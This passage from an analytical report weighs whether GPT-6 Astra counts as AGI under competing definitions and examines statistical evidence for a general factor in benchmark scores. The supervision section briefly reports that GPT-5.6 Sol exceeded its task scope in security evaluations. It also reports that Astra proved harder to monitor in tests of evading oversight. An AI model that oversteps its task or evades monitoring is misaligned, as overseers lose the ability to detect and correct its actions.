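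The standard does fail as a basis for prediction. We can credit people with general intelligence after a short conversation because we know a great deal about which human abilities go together. For example, we can assume that an olympiad medallist can count kiwis. The same medal is weaker evidence about a machine's other abilities, so Maudlin's point about background knowledge is right here, even for someone who doesn't care what goes on inside the machine. Chen and colleagues can answer that we have far more evidence about the models than about most people we meet. That evidence supports conclusions about the kinds of task people have tested, but not the further assumptions we would make about a person.

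The parity argument therefore succeeds for a modest sense of "general intelligence". Some current models can do about as wide a range of short intellectual tasks as an individual person, often at a higher level, and none of the critics gives a good reason not to call that general intelligence. But the argument doesn't show that a model will cope with an untested task as well as a person with the same record would. An employer who has watched a new employee draft ten good contracts can reasonably let her draft the eleventh unsupervised, because she will probably notice and ask if it contains something she doesn't understand. The employer would have to test separately whether a model does the same.

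## One model, several verdicts: GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days two of the best-known executives in the industry had said AGI was here. People disagreed about what a system has to do to count as AGI, but few disputed Astra's main test scores, so Astra is a good case for seeing how much the answer depends on the definition. It qualifies, or probably would, under a loose reading of some definitions, but under strict readings it either falls short or nobody has the evidence to say.

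### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI didn't make the claim formally in its launch materials.

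Brockman had been vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", without saying which. This is a prediction about what other people will say, and it could come true even if they don't agree on what the threshold is. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it had not happened that way.

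Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

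Huang had also declared AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. The test then was whether AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's September post didn't mention this test. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, has done it. By the March test, then, nobody has yet shown that AGI has arrived.

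The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, observed that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, however, says that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". An earlier article from the same outlet, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), gives the phrase as OpenAI's definition and quotes only his opinion that "we're there", so he may not have said it himself. Even if he did, the phrase would not have made his claim much clearer. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age.

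### The AGI Society's evaluation

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, from Turing's game onwards. It began by saying that none of these tests is generally accepted.

Astra itself had been tested on some abilities. ARC Prize had run the ARC-AGI-3 games independently, and OpenAI had published scores in mathematics, computer use, programming and office work. OpenAI's scores included 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with tools allowed. The Society accepts such results as evidence about several components of general intelligence.

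The Society found results only from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test, as it had for the imitation game. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on various other abilities that researchers count as part of general intelligence. Some proposals on the Society's list, such as the Robot Student Test, need a robot, and Astra has no body of its own.

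Tests that nobody has run on Astra count as neither passes nor failures. Suppose a definition requires success at eight tasks out of ten, and a system has passed three, failed one and never tried the other six. Its final total could be anything from three to nine, so nobody can say yet whether it qualifies. Five more passes would show that it does, and two more failures would show that it doesn't, because its total could then be at most seven.

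Results from other OpenAI models don't necessarily fill the gaps, because, as the AGI Society points out, several systems together may be able to do things that Astra can't do alone. Within days of the two executives' statements, for example, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and pose one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it.

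Results from older models are a better guide, since developers usually try to preserve earlier models' abilities, but they don't always succeed. Live Science reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. An earlier model's success or failure therefore makes the same result more likely for Astra, but it can't replace a test of Astra.

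### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The most demanding list that anyone applied to Astra came from a bet between Gary Marcus, the sceptic who had rejected earlier claims of AGI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) sets out ten tasks for AI systems to perform by the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

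They say four of the tasks are what one might expect of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the best humans. They don't label each task, but the order of their list suggests this grouping.

| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and answer questions about the plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
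| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide the bet. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems.

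On this grouping, an ordinary adult would score at most four. Someone who was also a skilled lawyer and a skilled programmer would reach six, and would still need two achievements from the last row. Almost no human would pass, but that isn't a flaw in the bet, because Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a generally intelligent system must manage eight.

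In September Marcus used the list to answer Huang, saying that Astra met only one or two of the ten, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports a more cautious estimate, that Astra "could" meet one or two. Either way, it is one critic's estimate, and the panel hasn't ruled. A low total would be weak evidence against AGI, since most people would have a low total too. Failing to follow a film or a novel would be stronger evidence.

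### The definitions side by side

The table applies five definitions to the same model. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the evidence rather than published by a named person or organisation.

| Definition | Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Loose reading | Strict reading | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Judges can't reliably tell it from a person | None direct; earlier GPT models passed short games with a persona | A short game with a persona: probably* | Hours with skilled judges: unknown* | Any Turing test of Astra |
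| Learning efficiency | Learns new things as efficiently as people do | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, in the Provider Adapter | Small new games: yes* | Everything people can learn: not shown (ARC Prize) | Learning that lasts for weeks, outside games |
| Human ability profile | Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | None direct; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Most domains, with saved notes as memory: unclear* | Every domain, with lasting memory in the model itself: no* | Scores for Astra, and for real adults |
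| Paid work | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench, about a fifth of freelance projects | Most tasks on a favourable list of computer work: probably* | Most paid work of every kind, unsupervised: no* | Tasks that represent the whole economy |
| Ten tasks | At least eight of the ten | Marcus's estimate of one or two | Adapted to each task within the bet's budget: unlikely* | As OpenAI released it: no (Marcus) | A ruling by the judges |

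The "probably" for paid work is generous. Astra scored above half on two of the three office benchmarks, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Charter requires a system to outperform people, and the share of tasks it completes doesn't measure that.

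Under the strict reading of the learning-efficiency definition, the verdict on Astra could easily become a clear "no". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he didn't name one. A single example would show that Astra can't yet learn everything people can, as long as more practice didn't fix the failure. It wouldn't change the verdict under the loose reading.

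### Choices that change the verdict

Each row of the table combines several decisions about what to require. We can see which decisions affect the verdict by changing one at a time while keeping Astra's results fixed.

The verdict on the ten tasks depends heavily on the comparison group. If the standard is an ordinary adult, only the first four tasks count, and the verdict changes from "no" to "open". ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence that Astra can learn a new video game, though its games are far simpler than most that people buy. The other three tasks would be fairly easy to test. Marcus's estimate implies that Astra fails at least two of the four, so he would still say no, but his claim would then be about ordinary abilities, which anyone could check. For learning efficiency, a tougher comparison group would change the "yes" to "unknown", because Astra's beating the median player on most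 levels doesn't show how it compares with the best player on each.

People often change the comparison group without noticing. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard tangible, and lists writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things such an adult can do, though hardly any can. Marcus helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, and Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Marcus then moved the debate to a list that partly describes superintelligence. The complaint is fair if Marcus treats completing eight of the ten tasks as a requirement for AGI.

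Any definition that includes physical tasks changes the "probably" for paid work to "no". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky included such tasks in 1970 when, according to Scientific American, he predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, tell a joke, grease a car and have a fight. The coffee test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet because they didn't want it to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Those are good reasons to limit a bet, but they don't show that physical skill is irrelevant to general intelligence.

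Requiring a model to keep learning after deployment would most affect the "yes" on learning efficiency. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, observes that what Astra learns in an ARC-AGI-3 game is gone when the run ends. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it is a detail whether memories end up in the model's weights (the numbers inside it) or in notes it writes for itself, provided that the system adapts to its user. If notes don't count, the "yes" becomes "no", and if they do, it becomes "unknown", because none of the games tests whether a lesson lasts.

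Whether Astra counts as reliable depends on the benchmark score required. If it has to score over 50 per cent, it passes OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam but fails AutomationBench. At 70 per cent it passes only OSWorld 2.0, and at 80 per cent it fails all three. The higher thresholds are reasonable for anyone who needs several tasks done in a row, because five independent tasks with a 72.6 per cent chance of success each would all succeed only about 20 per cent of the time.

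It is unclear even which hallucination rate to compare with the pass mark. OpenAI measured Astra's rate at 4.2 per cent in internal tests, while Artificial Analysis measured 51 per cent, according to Live Science. The tests presumably use different questions or count errors differently. A definition that includes "rarely makes things up" would therefore need to specify both the test and the rate.

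The verdict can also depend on which harness is allowed. With a pass mark of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra passes in the Provider Adapter and fails in the standard harness. Brockman told Stratechery that many of the written procedures OpenAI had built up to guide its models now make Astra perform worse. If that is generally true, a test with a heavily scripted harness could understate what Astra can do, and comparing models in identical software might be less neutral than it looks.

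### How much supervision is allowed

Forrester, unusually, declared AGI by criteria it had written beforehand. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It says Astra now meets the requirements for the first of four stages, which it calls "competent AGI". Its best evidence is that Astra wrote its own Python libraries (reusable code) during ARC-AGI-3 games, without anyone specifying them. Forrester considers collaboration the weakest of the three abilities, because current models don't build shared understanding the way a colleague does.

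Forrester published its criteria a year early, which protects it from the charge of fitting them to Astra. But its first stage drops the words "autonomously" and "across domains" from its general definition, and requires only that a system act effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. A narrow system with a careful supervisor could come close to meeting it. OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, so the same evidence can support Forrester's "yes" and a "no" under the Charter.

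Close supervision can use up much of the benefit of having a model do a task. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to watch over it for three hours. The model succeeded if we judge it by the result, but it may well have failed if we judge it by how much of his time it saved. GPT-5.6 was Astra's predecessor, so the story illustrates the choice between these two standards but isn't evidence about Astra.

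The evidence on how much supervision Astra needs is mixed. According to Live Science, OpenAI says that Astra never went beyond the scope of its task in security evaluations, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in almost half of the cases. That suggests Astra could safely be left alone for longer. But Axios reports that OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. A supervisor would therefore have to watch Astra more closely to notice when it oversteps. Until someone measures how often Astra oversteps in ordinary work and how easily supervisors can detect it, it is hard to say whether Astra is "highly autonomous" in a sense that an employer could rely on.

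### Newer models

Models released since September matter most for paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelance benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Astra in November. Fable's result can't count for Astra, for the same reason that the Navier–Stokes proof can't, but it does put the best available system within nine points of completing half the projects. Completing more than half would satisfy a loose reading of "most", though only for the kinds of work in the benchmark.

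The same progress can affect the bet between Marcus and Brundage, because the bet is about what any AI system can do by the end of 2027. If the Navier–Stokes proof survives independent scrutiny and the judges consider it a Nobel-calibre discovery, Brundage could be one task closer to winning. That wouldn't make Marcus's estimate for Astra less accurate, because Astra didn't find the proof.

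## Does "general" name one measurable property?

The verdicts on Astra differ partly because the definitions include different abilities. This would matter less if models that beat their rivals in one area, such as law, usually beat them in others, such as programming. "More general" would then describe something real, and people could check a definition against it. If strength in one area doesn't predict strength in others, two testers with different lists of abilities can rank the same models differently, and a single threshold for AGI is only a convention. Even if generality is one measurable property, people still have to choose a threshold, just as they have to choose what height counts as "tall".

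### From a table of scores to one number

Suppose four imaginary models take three tests and get these percentages.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The tests are all positively correlated, at 0.8 between maths and each of the other two tests and 0.4 between coding and law. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance between the models as possible. The weights are about 0.64 for maths and 0.54 each for coding and law. This first component accounts for 78 per cent of the variance. The second, the gap between coding and law scores, accounts for another 20 per cent. Model B stands out on the second component because its coding score is much higher than its law score.

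A large first component with positive weights on every test is a general factor. Factor analysis, the related method behind CHC theory, divides up only the variance that the tests share, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

The result depends heavily on which models are in the table. Without model D, the correlation between coding and law changes from 0.4 to −0.5, and the first component's share falls to 50 per cent, the same as the second's. Model D is better than the others at everything, so including it makes the models' abilities look like a single ability.

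### Why human abilities go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single underlying variable, g, to account for it. The first component of human test scores, which is used to estimate g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of their variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). It also helps predict people's education, health and performance at work.

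Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed the brain's speed or a particular brain network. But a general factor doesn't require a single cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small processes, so two tests correlate when they share some of those processes.

Han van der Maas and colleagues published another explanation, the mutualism model, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more from a maths book, for example, and a child who understands numbers can read about more subjects. Each ability settles at a level equal to the child's resources for it plus a fraction of the child's other abilities.

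Suppose there are only two abilities, reading and maths, and a child's level in each equals their resources for it plus half their level in the other. A child with resources of 4 for both ends up with 8 in both. A child with 10 for reading and 4 for maths ends up with 16 and 12, and so is better at maths than the first child despite having the same resources for it. If the two kinds of resource varied equally and were uncorrelated across a population, the two abilities would still have a correlation of 0.8. A psychologist who tested these children would find a strong general factor, although no general ability had caused it.

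The factor would still help with prediction among children who grew up in the same way. The cause matters when someone builds a new kind of system or trains one ability in isolation, because the correlation may then disappear.

### What the benchmark scores show

In an influential early result for AI, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced benchmark scores to a few underlying dimensions (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*). They could then use only simpler tests that didn't involve agents to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would act as agents. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance.

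Kearns did his own analysis of 19 sets of puzzles and reasoning questions, using thousands of openly available models. Krakauer used five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis. Four of Zhu's benchmarks, including GDPval, are "economic", meaning that they stand in for professional work or tool use.

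| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of variance |

Zhu counted different settings of one model separately, but found an even larger general factor with only one setting per model. The general factor is therefore easy to find, and in these studies it is larger than the usual one in people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the general factor accounts for a lower share of the variation in scores, about half. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores.

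Epoch also found a second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise. Models at one end are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's models filled that end and OpenAI's filled the other, so a colleague of the author immediately recognised the component as "Claude".

Researchers agree much less about this second dimension than about the first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Several Claude models are again near one end of their second dimension, but competition mathematics and agentic search, in which a model looks things up on the web by itself, are at the other end. Krakauer's second component separates school arithmetic and short programs from harder mathematics and science. Zhu cites studies that found between one and eight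 factors, and the number depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop counting. These studies have not yet produced anything like the fairly stable list of broad abilities that psychologists have for people.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two dimensions account for more than 90 per cent of the variance among models that took the same tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the table of scores is less than a quarter full, so the parts without gaps are small. The part with 13 benchmarks has only six models, which can differ along at most five dimensions however many tests they take.

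A model's position on a dimension can also be hard to determine. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimated three factors from answers to individual questions and, for each factor, calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of the top five models. Every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts that the model's score on the benchmark will be

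score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent. A model five units above should score 99.3 per cent, and another unit would add less than half a percentage point. Scores on easy benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of which of two strong models is better.

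In the version Ho and colleagues describe, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions come close to 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and publishes a score only for models with results on at least four benchmarks.

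Ho and colleagues built the index by assuming a single dimension of capability, so its existence isn't evidence for one. They say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula's fit is evidence, however. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81 per cent of the variance on average. The index also closely tracks METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. The prediction errors also show a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

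The index is less suitable as a definition of AGI because, like an average, it can hide an uneven profile. Epoch gives the example of a model whose mathematics scores match an index of 160 but whose other scores lower its overall index to 155. The spacing between index values also depends partly on the formula. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, and the index has the same problem. A threshold of 170 would be exact, but someone would still have to find out what systems above it can do.

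### Where the correlations could come from

A general factor can arise from the choice of tests. If five out of six tests concern mathematics, the factor will mostly measure mathematics. Such overlap probably doesn't fully explain the general factor in AI models' scores. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, so even tests of different subjects rank the models similarly.

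Shared training could also make benchmark scores correlate. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and they know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. Epoch's author contrasts two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The author takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

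Size and time can also produce a general factor, as model D did in the example. A large model from 2026 will beat a small one from 2023 at almost anything. Three researchers tried to remove this effect:

- Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in each model. The average correlation between his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.
- Krakauer removed the trend over time, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent.
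- Zhu adjusted for release date, because the size of most leading models is secret. The first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the data are also consistent with no fall at all.

A substantial general factor remained each time. The adjustments may also remove too much, since newer models are better partly because developers have found methods that improve many abilities at once.

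Two claims that the general factor weakens or disappears are less convincing. Kearns says his preferred statistical model, which accounts for size, replaces the dominant factor with two large ones that explain 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But a version that ignored size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent. Both versions first stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, which seems to have split the factor. But a similar adjustment made the first factor larger in Zhu's data.

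Krakauer argues that the general factor has declined as developers have built specialised reasoning models, because its share of the variance in scores fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after September 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, so one more could change it greatly. He also treats the correlations that remain after removing the general factor, which average −0.24, as evidence of specialisation. But all five of his tests have nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25 even if they are pure noise.

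### Abilities missing from the tables

A strong general factor is compatible with a very jagged profile, because the analysis begins by subtracting the average score on each test. Suppose models A to D also take a test of remembering instructions for a month, and score 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent. These scores correlate perfectly with their maths scores. Adding the test raises the first component's share from 78 to 83 per cent, even though all four models do very badly on it. The general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can't show that any of them is good at everything.

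If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything. This may have hidden some of the largest gaps in AI ability. For instance, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, so data from only these two models couldn't show whether memory improves along with mathematics.

Most factor studies also leave out physical skill, learning on the job and consistency over repeated attempts. These are expensive to test, and some require weeks or a robot. Consistency matters because a model that sometimes completes long tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones, as METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. A single average score can hide this difference. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes mainly from short tests on a computer, and nobody knows how far it applies beyond them.

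### Does a maths benchmark measure maths?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns explains two standard ways to check it. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with one another than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a maths test correlates just as well with a geography quiz as with another maths test, its scores are poor evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

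GSM8K is a benchmark of school maths problems on which the best models score above 90 per cent. Krakauer found that its scores rise along with those on MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, so it has some convergent validity. Its discriminant validity looks poor because, after he removed the trend over time, GSM8K correlated most closely with HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, at 0.90. With only 19 models this is a weak result, but it suggests that GSM8K measured something like following a procedure step by step as much as it measured mathematics.

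Scores are even harder to interpret when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all get close to full marks. The small differences between them may reflect faulty questions or the required answer format, and models may have seen the questions during training. GSM8K is also the source of the problem about Oliver's kiwis, in which an irrelevant remark misled models. A high score is still decent evidence that a model can solve school problems in their usual form, but it no longer helps to compare leading models or predict how they will handle unfamiliar kinds of problems.

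Other benchmarks have had little scrutiny of this kind. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53 per cent of which came with any evidence of construct validity. High correlations between tests may show that models have a general ability, or that the tests are redundant. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* accepts both explanations, and proposes new tests of more basic mental tasks to find out what the usual benchmarks miss.

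### What a general score predicts

A model's general score predicts its results on other benchmarks well. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the rest. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict the rest of a model's public scores from five benchmarks, with a typical error of about four points. Someone who knows how well a model does at science questions and programming can therefore reasonably guess its score on GDPval.

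The prediction is less reliable for models released at about the same time. Epoch AI warns that scores on benchmarks covering a long period will correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Buyers usually choose between current models, and the second dimension may matter more for that choice than the first.

There is much less evidence that a general score predicts success at real work. Zhu's averages included the other economic benchmarks, so they don't show how well academic tests alone would predict economic ones. All of Zhu's tests are also benchmarks, not real work. The gap between GPT-5.2's results on GDPval and on freelance projects is a reason not to use one to predict the other. No study here shows that a general score predicts whether a model will remember a correction for weeks or be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

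"General" therefore names a measurable property, but a narrower one than most definitions of AGI need. It is a language model's tendency to outperform other language models across the usual tests. This is enough to justify calling one model more generally capable than another when the gap is large, but not to support a threshold above which a system can do whatever a person can.

To test whether the property is broader, researchers could give the same academic tests, freelance projects and tasks lasting several weeks to twenty or thirty models released within a few months of one another. The leading models' freelance scores now vary enough to make this worthwhile. If academic scores predicted the other results well, a definition could rely on a fairly short list of tests. Epoch suggests adding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for, though outsiders can't easily tell what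 is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

A training experiment would provide more evidence about what causes the general factor. A developer could train several copies of one model, each on a different skill such as contract law or chemistry, and then test every copy on all the skills. If training in one skill regularly improved the others, that would support either a common ability or something like mutualism, and tests of a few skills could stand in for tests of many. If each copy improved only at what it had practised, today's general factor would mostly be a result of developers training their models in everything at once. A definition of AGI would then have to list every ability it requires, and testers would have to check each separately.

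## Are disputes about AGI empty?

Some disputes about AGI would end if people stopped using the word. Others would continue in different words, because the people in them expect different things to happen or want different things done. The philosopher David Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, have each described a way to tell the two kinds apart. A good test case arose in November 2026, when a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and prominent people in AI argued about whether superintelligence had arrived.

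### Taking the word away

The best-known example of an argument over words comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James's camping companions couldn't agree on whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that the man does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once they had settled what the phrase meant, they had nothing left to argue about.

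Chalmers turns this into a general method in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term means. To test for this, the parties stop using the term and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. Otherwise, it was probably verbal.

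The "probably" is there because people may have no other words for stating a real disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether we ought to eat meat, for example, may find that every other way of stating the question uses "ought" or a synonym. It would be odd to conclude that they disagree only about a word. Chalmers thinks a few concepts may be "bedrock" in this way, so that people can disagree about them without being able to restate the disagreement in simpler terms.

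He also describes a method for disputes of the form "What is X?", which is to replace X with two new terms, X₁ and X₂, one for each party's meaning. Suppose a supporter of OpenAI's Charter and a supporter of ARC Prize disagree about what AGI is. AGI₁ would be a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and AGI₂ a system that can learn everything people can learn, at least as efficiently. The two may well agree about which existing systems meet each description but still disagree about whether a machine could be AGI₁ without being AGI₂. One might think that enough training data can cover most jobs, and the other that jobs change too often for that. This disagreement is about machines and jobs, and it was hard to see while they used "AGI" for both meanings.

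Yudkowsky gave similar advice in two blog posts from 2008. In "Disputing Definitions", Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means an experience of hearing. They end up arguing about dictionaries, though both would expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up the crash. "Taboo Your Words" recommends describing what you mean without using the disputed word or its synonyms, as in the party game Taboo. Barring the synonyms matters for AGI, because someone who gives up the term could otherwise say "human-level AI" or "truly intelligent" and have the same argument again.

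### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error when counting primes below a million can't exceed about 550, and for larger numbers this limit grows only a little faster than the number's square root. Mathematicians have long believed the hypothesis but haven't been able to prove it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof.

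On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found one with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written.

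No one could read 17 million lines in a day, but the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of checked mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains this by going through four criteria, which a mathematics blog had published on 12 November:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it, because it was part of Mathlib.
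- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

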